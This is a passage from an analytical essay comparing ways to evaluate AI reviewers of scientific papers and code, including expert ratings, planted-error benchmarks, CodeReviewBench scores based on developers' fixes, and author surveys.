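Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be low just because nearly all the answers are the same. AC1 is reasonable for judging whether raters usually agree. But a developer who wants to delete wrong comments needs raters to agree on which ones are wrong, and the low kappa suggests they may not. Out of 100 items, each scientist would have called about 11 incorrect. Since the two disagreed on about 14 items, both would have called only about four of the same items incorrect. So when one expert called an item incorrect, the other agreed only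 about a third of the time. I would get a second opinion before deleting a comment on one expert's word.

The two scientists agreed least on significance, choosing the same level for 59.9% of items, so any single label of "significant" is unreliable. The comparison between reviewers is more dependable because it averages over hundreds of items and the same scientists rated both the human and AI items.

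### Matches as a test of correctness

These ratings give numbers for the four-cell table used to sort the comments on the X-ray paper. About 74% of AI comments matched a comment by at least one human reviewer of the same paper. Of those, 84.4% were correct, compared with 81.8% of the rest.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer made the same criticism | 62 | 12 |
| No human reviewer did | 21 | 5 |

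Out of 100 comments, a developer who accepted only the matched ones would reject about 21 correct comments and accept about 12 wrong ones. The developer would therefore judge 67 correctly, whereas accepting all 100 unread would be right more than 80 times. When comments had to be good on all three criteria, 54.8% of the matched comments and 48.1% of the others passed, so matching would be right about 54 times in 100, only slightly better than chance.

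The table is only an illustration, because it multiplies averages that Kim and colleagues calculated separately. The share of matched comments is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 65.5% to 84.1%, which would put the number of correct comments rejected between 13 and 28.

A match with a human comment is still weak evidence that an AI comment is important. Among correct AI comments, the scientists gave the highest significance rating to 63.5% of those with a human counterpart and 57.6% of those without.

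### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues turned the ratings into an automatic test, PeerReview Bench, which covers 78 of the papers. It uses human comments only where experts endorsed them, and it judges the AI reviewer's comments on their merits:

coverage = endorsed human comments that the AI reviewer matches ÷ all endorsed human comments

precision = AI comments that an AI judge rates good on all three criteria ÷ all AI comments

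On the X-ray paper, experts would endorse only the human comment about the single hospital. An AI reviewer that repeated all three human complaints would get full coverage but a precision of one in three. One that raised the single hospital and the shared patients would score 100% on both measures. Plain matching ranked the first reviewer above the second.

| AI reviewer | Comments per paper | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
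|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at most 5 comments | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at most 5 comments | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4, at most 15 comments | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6 |
| OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7, no limit | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9 |

When GPT-5.4 could write more than five comments, its coverage rose by more than half and its precision didn't fall, so the limit had caused much of its low coverage. Coverage still depends on what the human reviewers noticed, so finding the shared patients would improve an AI reviewer's precision but not its coverage. The results don't include a human reviewer's scores, so it is unclear how good 42% is.

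The precision figures depend on the AI judge, and there are reasons to doubt its judgments. Kim and colleagues tested three models as judges, and the models agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a scientist 87.9% of the time. But if the scientists called about 89% of items correct, a judge that called every item correct would have agreed with them about 89% of the time.

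The benchmark also gives GPT-5.2 a precision of 88.9%, but the scientists rated only 60.0% of its items good on all three criteria. The two figures are much closer for Gemini 3.0 Pro, at 53.4% and 50.2%. The benchmark may not have scored exactly the same reviews as the scientists rated, but its judge seems to be far more lenient toward GPT-5.2 than toward Gemini 3.0 Pro, which would distort a ranking. A developer could check for this by having experts rate a sample of comments from each system.

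### What the experts said about the AI reviewers

The scientists' remarks are the best argument for still consulting human comments. After the 54 complaints about ignored field norms, the next largest group was 46 complaints that an AI reviewer's demands were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. In most of these cases, the AI reviewer had its facts right but overstated their importance, as GPT-5.2 did with the particle-physics paper.

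Human comments can help correct this. If hundreds of reviews in particle physics never ask for a certain kind of data, an AI reviewer that demands it should at least explain why this paper is different.

A further 37 remarks were about something the AI reviewer said was missing but the paper included. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The expert replied with the line numbers of the correction, which had its own equation. Reviewer 2 made the same kind of mistake, which anyone with the paper can catch.

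The experts also made 132 remarks about the AI reviewers' strengths. The largest group, 45, praised their attention to statistics and methods, and 28 praised them for reading the authors' code. For one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared a central formula with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes too long. Human comments would rarely contain such a criticism, so a model trained on them would have trouble learning to make it.

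### AI reviews against well-paid reviewers

Experts can also compare whole reviews instead of rating each comment. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) reported a very one-sided result in favor of the AI reviews. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists well to comment on drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with web search and instructions written for it.

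GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews in pairs, overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the area. They also found that the rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of the rate in the human reviews.

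An AI judge may favour AI reviews. Li (2026) raises this objection in *Is AI review better than human review?*, citing a critique in which Baumann and colleagues argue that AI models think alike. This bias could arise in two ways, and King and Worthington's precautions deal better with one than with the other.

The judge might prefer the way AI models write, and so might people. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) had four judges rank a comment by ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, alongside the three most popular human answers to each of 280 requests for code review. The judges tended to rank ChatGPT's comment highest, even above the answer the programmer had accepted. They had instructions to ignore style, but Heumüller and Ortmeier couldn't rule out that ChatGPT's polished wording had swayed them, and suggested having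 an AI polish the human comments too. King and Worthington did something similar by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They say the AI reviews won by every criterion they measured.

The judge might also prefer the points that it would have made itself, however they are worded. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company than the reviewer, but that may not be enough. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers from three companies made the same criticisms as each other about six times as often as human reviewers did. GPT-5.5 could therefore rate Claude's criticisms as important partly because it would have raised them too. Giving the judge the paper doesn't remove this problem. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when King and Worthington did so, GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132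 of the 134 pairs.

Human judges are the best answer to this objection, and the study had three, all former journal editors. Each compared ten pairs without knowing which review was the AI's, and they too preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. Li objects that the editors did not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would, so they couldn't really judge scientific depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Both objections matter, because Kim and colleagues' specialists often rejected criticisms for reasons that an outsider wouldn't know. Thirty judgements about ten papers is also a small sample.

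Erz also complains that a language model drew up the areas of comparison, that nobody compared them with a list made by people, and that few of the papers were qualitative. But Erz credits the study with many checks and believes that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

The low rate of incorrect claims is harder to attribute to taste, but it conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models Kim and colleagues tested, the papers came from different fields, and the two teams checked claims differently. Specialists could help resolve the conflict by rating the individual criticisms in a sample of the rapidPeer reviews.

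Even if the result holds, it concerns reviews like rapidPeer's, which focus on helping authors revise rather than on whether a journal should publish the paper. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) therefore calls the study a limited demonstration that AI can improve papers, and wants accountable editors and trusted human reviewers to keep deciding what to publish. However, King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers.

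### Errors with known answers

Raters can be swayed by style or disagree about importance. Planted errors, like Teo and colleagues' contradictions, avoid both problems.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight subjects, from genomics to econometrics. A program first looks for suitable places for errors, such as equations, proofs and descriptions of experiments. A language model then writes the errors, and a second model throws out those that look like typos or aren't wrong. An AI reviewer gets credit for an error only if one of its comments quotes the altered passage and an AI judge finds that the comment explains the same problem.

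The best system was OpenAIReview, which reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. On 24 of the papers, it caught more errors than the same model, GPT-5.5, did when it read the paper in one go:

| Planted error | GPT-5.5 with one prompt | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
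| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Altered formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The researchers inspected 40 of the planted errors and judged that 33 were real, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. If that sample is typical, a perfect reviewer might score as little as 82.5%, so 71.6% is a better result than it would be if a perfect reviewer scored 100%.

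Like Teo and colleagues' test, this one does not count false complaints. OpenAIReview makes about 19 comments per paper, and any comment on an unaltered passage might be a mistake or might point to a fault in the original paper. The commercial system Reviewer3 caught only 26.5% of the errors, but it gives just a few high-priority comments, so its score is weak evidence of how useful they are. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, measured both missed errors and false complaints. The researchers planted 90 errors to see how many their system caught, and had people check every problem it reported in 60 published papers to see how many were real.

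Language models wrote the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test, so it may over-represent the kinds that language models can detect. The method also tends to change what a paper contains, while the flaws in real papers are often omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting information. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. AI reviewers of agents' instruction files had the same weakness.

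A planted error can also be too trivial to matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded each error from subtle to blatant, and almost every system caught more of the blatant ones. The grades make the scores easier to interpret, because missing a blatant error is clearly worse than missing a subtle one.

Some AI reviewers notice an error but don't report it. In a test with one error planted in each of 115 papers, *ProReviewer* caught only 27% of the errors. In some of the failures, it had identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. Fixing these failures requires better selection of comments, whereas a reviewer that never noticed the error needs to get better at reading papers.

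Software projects keep records of bugs and their fixes, so researchers can test AI reviewers on real errors instead of inventing them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts with bug reports from Python projects. To find the pull request that introduced each bug, it looks up which one last changed the lines that the fix later altered. An AI reviewer then examines that pull request and is tested on whether it reports the bug. The method can pick the wrong pull request, since the last change to a line isn't always the one that broke it.

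These bugs are useful because they all got past human reviewers and were merged, unlike the problems in a test built from review comments, which reviewers had caught. On 174 pull requests, the best AI reviewers found about a third of the bugs. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide on merges. However, their collection can't be used to compare how well AI reviewers and people find bugs, because it excludes any bug that a reviewer caught before the merge.

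Each pull request in the test has only one known bug, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a bug if it reports a different real problem. Pereira and colleagues therefore also had AI judges assess what share of the comments were useful. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1% of the bugs, but the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that tested only for usefulness would not have learned how many bugs the product missed.

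### When the answer key is wrong

Known answers can be wrong too. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated an experiment by Jin and Chen, who had found that language models reject many more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code as well as give a verdict. The experiment depends on pairs of short programs, one labelled correct and the other labelled buggy.

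Farrag found that the tests behind most of these labels had never run. In one collection, each test defined its checks inside a function that nothing called, so every program that loaded passed, including all 533 copies of the "correct" programs and 252 of the buggy ones. Once Farrag called the function, 507 of the "correct" copies passed and none of the buggy programs did.

Farrag then tested the programs more thoroughly, and later checked disputed ones against the written requirements. Six current models reviewed the programs, and the share of "correct" programs that they rejected fell with each correction to the labels:

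| Labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| After stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After checking disputed programs against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The rows don't cover exactly the same programs, but most of the apparent false alarms after the stronger tests came from programs that really were defective, including some that failed on very large integers. In one round of checks, Farrag confirmed defects in 39 programs that had passed the stronger tests. In 29 of them, a model that rejected the program had identified the defect. Asking for an explanation and a fix still increased false rejections, but only by about two percentage points after the last correction.

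An AI reviewer's disagreement with the answer key is therefore a good reason to check the key, just as an unmatched comment is a reason to check the paper. But checking only the disagreements biases the result in the AI's favour. Farrag looked mainly at programs that at least one model had rejected, which could reveal labels that had counted unfairly against the models but few that had counted unfairly for them. Checking a random sample of the programs that every model accepted would show how many defects both the models and the tests had missed.

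## Using authors' responses as evidence

Expert ratings and planted errors take work for every comment or paper tested. GitHub already has evidence that takes less work to collect, because it records what authors did after a reviewer commented on their code. If an author changed the code to address a comment, the comment was presumably worth making. Authors usually know the project better than an outside expert does, but they also want to get their code merged.

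### How CodeReviewBench works

Zhang and colleagues built *CodeReviewBench* on this idea. Every day, a program searches the public record of GitHub activity for pull requests on which any of 25 AI reviewers has commented, and samples up to 500 per reviewer. It downloads the code, the comments and all later changes. If the project merged the pull request, an AI judge (GPT-5 Nano) then does three things:

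1. It reads the code as it stood at the time of the review, along with the AI reviewer's comments, and lists each suggestion.
2. It reads what the developers changed afterwards and lists each problem they fixed.
3. It decides whether each suggestion raises substantially the same concern as one of the fixes. A partial overlap is enough.

The scores follow from the matches:

precision = suggestions that match a later fix ÷ all suggestions

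recall = later fixes that match a suggestion ÷ all later fixes

Recall is like coverage, but with fixes in place of reference comments. The benchmark averages both scores over pull requests and combines them into F1 as before.

Suppose a programmer adds discount codes to an online shop, and an AI reviewer makes three comments. The first warns that two customers who pay at the same moment could both use a code meant for one purchase. The second points out a misspelt variable name and supplies the corrected line. The third claims that a large discount could make the total negative, but the code already prevents that. The programmer agrees with the first comment but leaves the problem for later because a sale launches tomorrow, and corrects the spelling with one click. While testing, the programmer also fixes a rounding error that the reviewer missed, and the project merges the change.

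One of the three suggestions matches a fix, and one of the two fixes matches a suggestion. The serious warning counts against the reviewer exactly as much as the false one. Here is how two less talkative reviewers would have scored with the same programmer:

| Comments made | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| Spelling only | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Double use of a code only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

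The reviewer that found the only serious problem ranks last. Recall is also an odd measure because the reviewer's own comments influence which problems get fixed. If the programmer hadn't found the rounding error, the spelling correction would have been the only fix, and the spelling-only reviewer would have had perfect recall.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark gives a suggestion the developer valued but didn't act on the same score as a wrong one, and that it doesn't count fixes made in a later pull request. With enough data, such errors matter less if they affect all AI reviewers equally, but they would still favour a reviewer that specialised in easy fixes.

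### What happens to the silent pull requests

The benchmark covers more than 500,000 pull requests, but over half show no human activity after the AI review. In those cases, the developer may have found the comments useless or never read them. Zhang and colleagues therefore filter the data. Excluding pull requests opened by bots leaves 88.6%, and limiting how many can come from one author in one project leaves 83.8%. Requiring at least one human comment or code change after the review leaves 41.3%.

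The last filter hardly changes average precision, which is 59.6% with it and 59.2% without it. This is only limited reassurance, because dropping the filter adds only about 10,600 scored pull requests to the original 88,155. Most of the silent pull requests evidently had no score with or without the filter.

AI reviewers are also used in different settings. Copilot's precision is 1.5 percentage points below the other tools', but it often reviews code for people working alone, who respond less. After adjusting for differences such as project activity, programming language and the size of the change, Zhang and colleagues put Copilot 1.2 points ahead. Most other tools ranked about the same as before.

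### Checking the scores against experts

Software engineers repeated the judge's matching for 125 suggestions. They were unsure about 14, and agreed with the judge on 95 of the other 111, or 85.6%. They worked from the judge's own list of fixes, so this check wouldn't reveal any fixes missing from it. A match also doesn't prove that the developer acted because of the comment. However, a stricter judge that looked for a direct response to each comment agreed with the original 82% of the time and gave almost the same average scores.

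In a second check, engineers assessed 150 AI comments and found that 60.7% identified real issues. Across 11 AI reviewers, the share of comments that identified real issues had a rank correlation of 0.688 with the reviewer's precision on the benchmark. This is encouraging, but some reviewers contributed only six or seven comments. The correlation is also across reviewers, so it doesn't show that developers act on the better comments within a review.

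The two measures aren't fully independent either. The engineers saw the final code, including fixes made after the review, and often called a comment only partly accurate because the problem was already gone. Zhang and colleagues sensibly counted those comments as real issues, but they make up 55 of the 91 real issues, so the engineers' measure depends partly on whether a fix followed, which is also what the benchmark measures.

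### Comparison with an expert-made list

Zhang and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on a fixed set of 50 pull requests, for which experts had listed 136 issues. In this test, a comment counts as correct if it matches a listed issue, regardless of how the pull request's author responded. For the 11 AI reviewers in both tests, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.69 for precision but −0.05 for F1. The precision correlation is uncertain because there were so few reviewers (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.94).

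Part of the reason is that the two tests define a missed problem differently. An author may put off a problem that an expert would list, or fix one that only someone on the project would care about. But recall still had a correlation of 0.53, so this can't be the whole explanation. F1 depends most on the lower of its two components. When authors' actions are the standard, precision is usually higher than recall, whereas with the experts' list it is usually lower. F1 therefore mostly reflects recall in one test and precision in the other. Two invented reviewers show the effect:

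| | Authors' actions: precision / recall | F1 | Experts' list: precision / recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reviewer | 80% / 40% | 53% | 50% / 55% | 52% |
| Thorough reviewer | 60% / 55% | 57% | 35% / 70% | 47% |

In both tests, the first reviewer has higher precision and the second has higher recall, but which one has the higher F1 depends on the test. A team would do better to look at precision and recall separately and decide how many useless comments it will tolerate to catch one more bug.

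The experts' list also has faults. Zhang and colleagues found 41 groups of similar comments in which at least three independent tools raised a concern that wasn't on the list. For example, ten tools reported the same off-by-one error, and five warned that a page could run an attacker's code. Many of the largest groups described real bugs, although tools can share mistakes. The list also includes six issues that none of 20 tools found, four of which were minor points of style. At least three other entries were wrong or debatable, including a complaint about a method that the author had left unfinished on purpose.

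Authors' actions are more convincing for tracking one tool over time, because its users probably don't change much from week to week. Zhang and colleagues detected eight sudden shifts in daily F1, five of which coincided with updates the vendors had announced. They had before-and-after results on the 50 pull requests for five of the shifts, and all five moved in the same direction.

The researchers have commercial interests in this work. Most of them work at Martian, which funded the study and maintains the benchmark. One works at Greptile and another at Augment. Both companies make AI reviewers that the benchmark evaluates, and the experts' list builds on data the two companies released. The team audited and revised that data before using it, and has published its code, its prompts and a sample of the pull requests.

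### Training on accepted and ignored comments

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from the developers' choices. They fine-tuned a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on suggestions that developers had accepted. Then they showed it pairs of suggestions by the same AI reviewer on the same pull request, one accepted and one ignored, and trained it to prefer the accepted one. For comparison, they trained another copy with the two labels swapped. One setup used the whole change, and the other used only the block of code under discussion and the lines around it. These are the F1 scores on 60 new pull requests, measured against what the developers fixed:

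| Training | Whole change | One block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| Accepted suggestions only | 56.2% | 41.3% |
| Accepted suggestions, then pairs with real labels | 56.3% | 49.5% |
| Accepted suggestions, then pairs with swapped labels | 50.2% | 40.9% |

Training on real labels beat training on swapped ones by 6.1 points in one setup and 8.6 in the other, so the labels probably contain something a model can learn. The practical benefit is less clear. With the whole change, the model trained on real labels beat the untrained one by 3.3 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the first stage, before it saw any pairs. With one block, it did worse than the untrained model. The researchers trained each version only once, and the wide confidence intervals overlap. The test also used developers' fixes as the right answers, so a model that had only learned to suggest easy fixes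 could have done well.

### Why programmers turn comments down

Programmers' replies show how often they reject a comment for reasons other than its being wrong. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. A language model sorted the replies into categories that the researchers had developed by hand. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

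In 42% of the rejections, the comment was valid but didn't fit what the developer intended or preferred. For example, one programmer replied to a CodeRabbit comment about missing error handling in a new function that the omission was deliberate because the code was a prototype. Adding such comments to the accepted ones raises the share of valid comments from 36% to 60%. But the 60% figure depends on the developers' replies being accurate, and fewer than one in ten of CodeRabbit's comments on particular lines got a reply.

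The result also depends heavily on what counts as acting on a comment. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread as resolved on GitHub. That was true of 72.9% of Copilot's comments, but a developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything. Zhong and colleagues looked only at comments that proposed replacement code, and checked whether the merged code had moved closer to the proposal. By that test, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions.

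Both measures also miss some useful comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. The developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them and said it was incorrect in 67. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted. Only 28.7% were incorrect, and in 24.0% of cases the developer had fixed the problem another way.

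Developers also accept comments partly because they are convenient to act on. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the best predictor that a developer would resolve a comment was whether it included code the developer could apply directly. Developers were less likely to resolve long comments. A company that trained its AI reviewer to get comments accepted could therefore raise its acceptance rate by offering more small corrections like the misspelt variable. Zhang and colleagues expect developers to learn to ignore a tool that makes too many trivial comments, which would lower its precision. This would discourage comments nobody wants, but the tool could still make trivial ones that developers accept with a single click.

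Comparisons between AI and human reviewers need particular care, because programmers have reasons to follow a human's comment that have nothing to do with its quality. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 56.5% of human suggestions, over three times the rate for AI. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of human comments led to changes, compared with at most 19.2% for any of four older AI tools. Some of this gap surely reflects better comments from humans, but a human reviewer may also be able to block the merge and will probably notice being ignored.

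A developer who keeps separate "raised" and "valid" fields for each comment could add a third for the author's response, with values such as "fixed", "rejected as wrong", "intended", "postponed" and "no reply". Only "rejected as wrong" is direct evidence against a comment, and even then the author may be mistaken. In the discount example, the developer would record the response to the warning about double use as "postponed" and still mark the warning as valid.

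### What authors of papers say about their reviews

Paper authors can't ignore their reviewers as easily, which makes their compliance weaker evidence that a comment was good. They may run an experiment they consider pointless to get a reviewer's approval. Their written replies can still help with training. Like Ma and colleagues, *RbtAct* (2026) uses them to train a model to write comments that authors can act on. Another option is to ask authors what they thought of their reviews, but two surveys that did this had opposite results.

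Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs about the human and AI reviews at the AAAI conference. They collected 5,834 responses, each about one review, with answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). But they also thought AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more than human ones did (by 0.38 points) and contained more technical errors (0.22). The differences were larger among authors than among reviewers and chairs.

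The AI reviews had an advantage in this comparison because they carried no score or recommendation, whereas authors may resent a human review that argues for rejection. Resentment is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough. But taking part was voluntary, and authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, although 22,977 papers had received one.

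Authors were also divided on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviewers left out, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% thought it found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it missed points that a person would probably have caught.

For the second survey, reported in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) contacted 408 authors whose papers had been through Review Commons, a service that reviews life-science papers without deciding whether to publish them. The authors received a new review of the same paper by qed, an AI tool that maps a paper's claims and looks for gaps in the support for each. On average, the 109 who rated both kinds of review found the human ones more critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based. The two scored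 about the same on clarity and politeness.

This was a harder test for the AI than AAAI's, because authors compared one AI review with the combined reports of typically three people, whereas each AAAI response concerned a single review. The surveys also covered different fields and AI systems, so both results could be right. In both surveys, authors knew which reviews were AI-written. Lemberger and colleagues had interests on each side, as two of them founded qed and the third runs Review Commons.

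Authors may also prefer a review simply because it gives them less work. Li concedes this but thinks a long review that misses the main scientific issues is far worse. Li points out that AAAI didn't require authors to answer the AI review point by point, which made its long list of minor issues easier to forgive. The authors in the second survey didn't have to answer the AI review either, and its results couldn't affect their papers, yet they still preferred the human reviews. By late October 2026, Li had found no study of how AI reviews affect a normal review process, in which authors have to respond to every comment.
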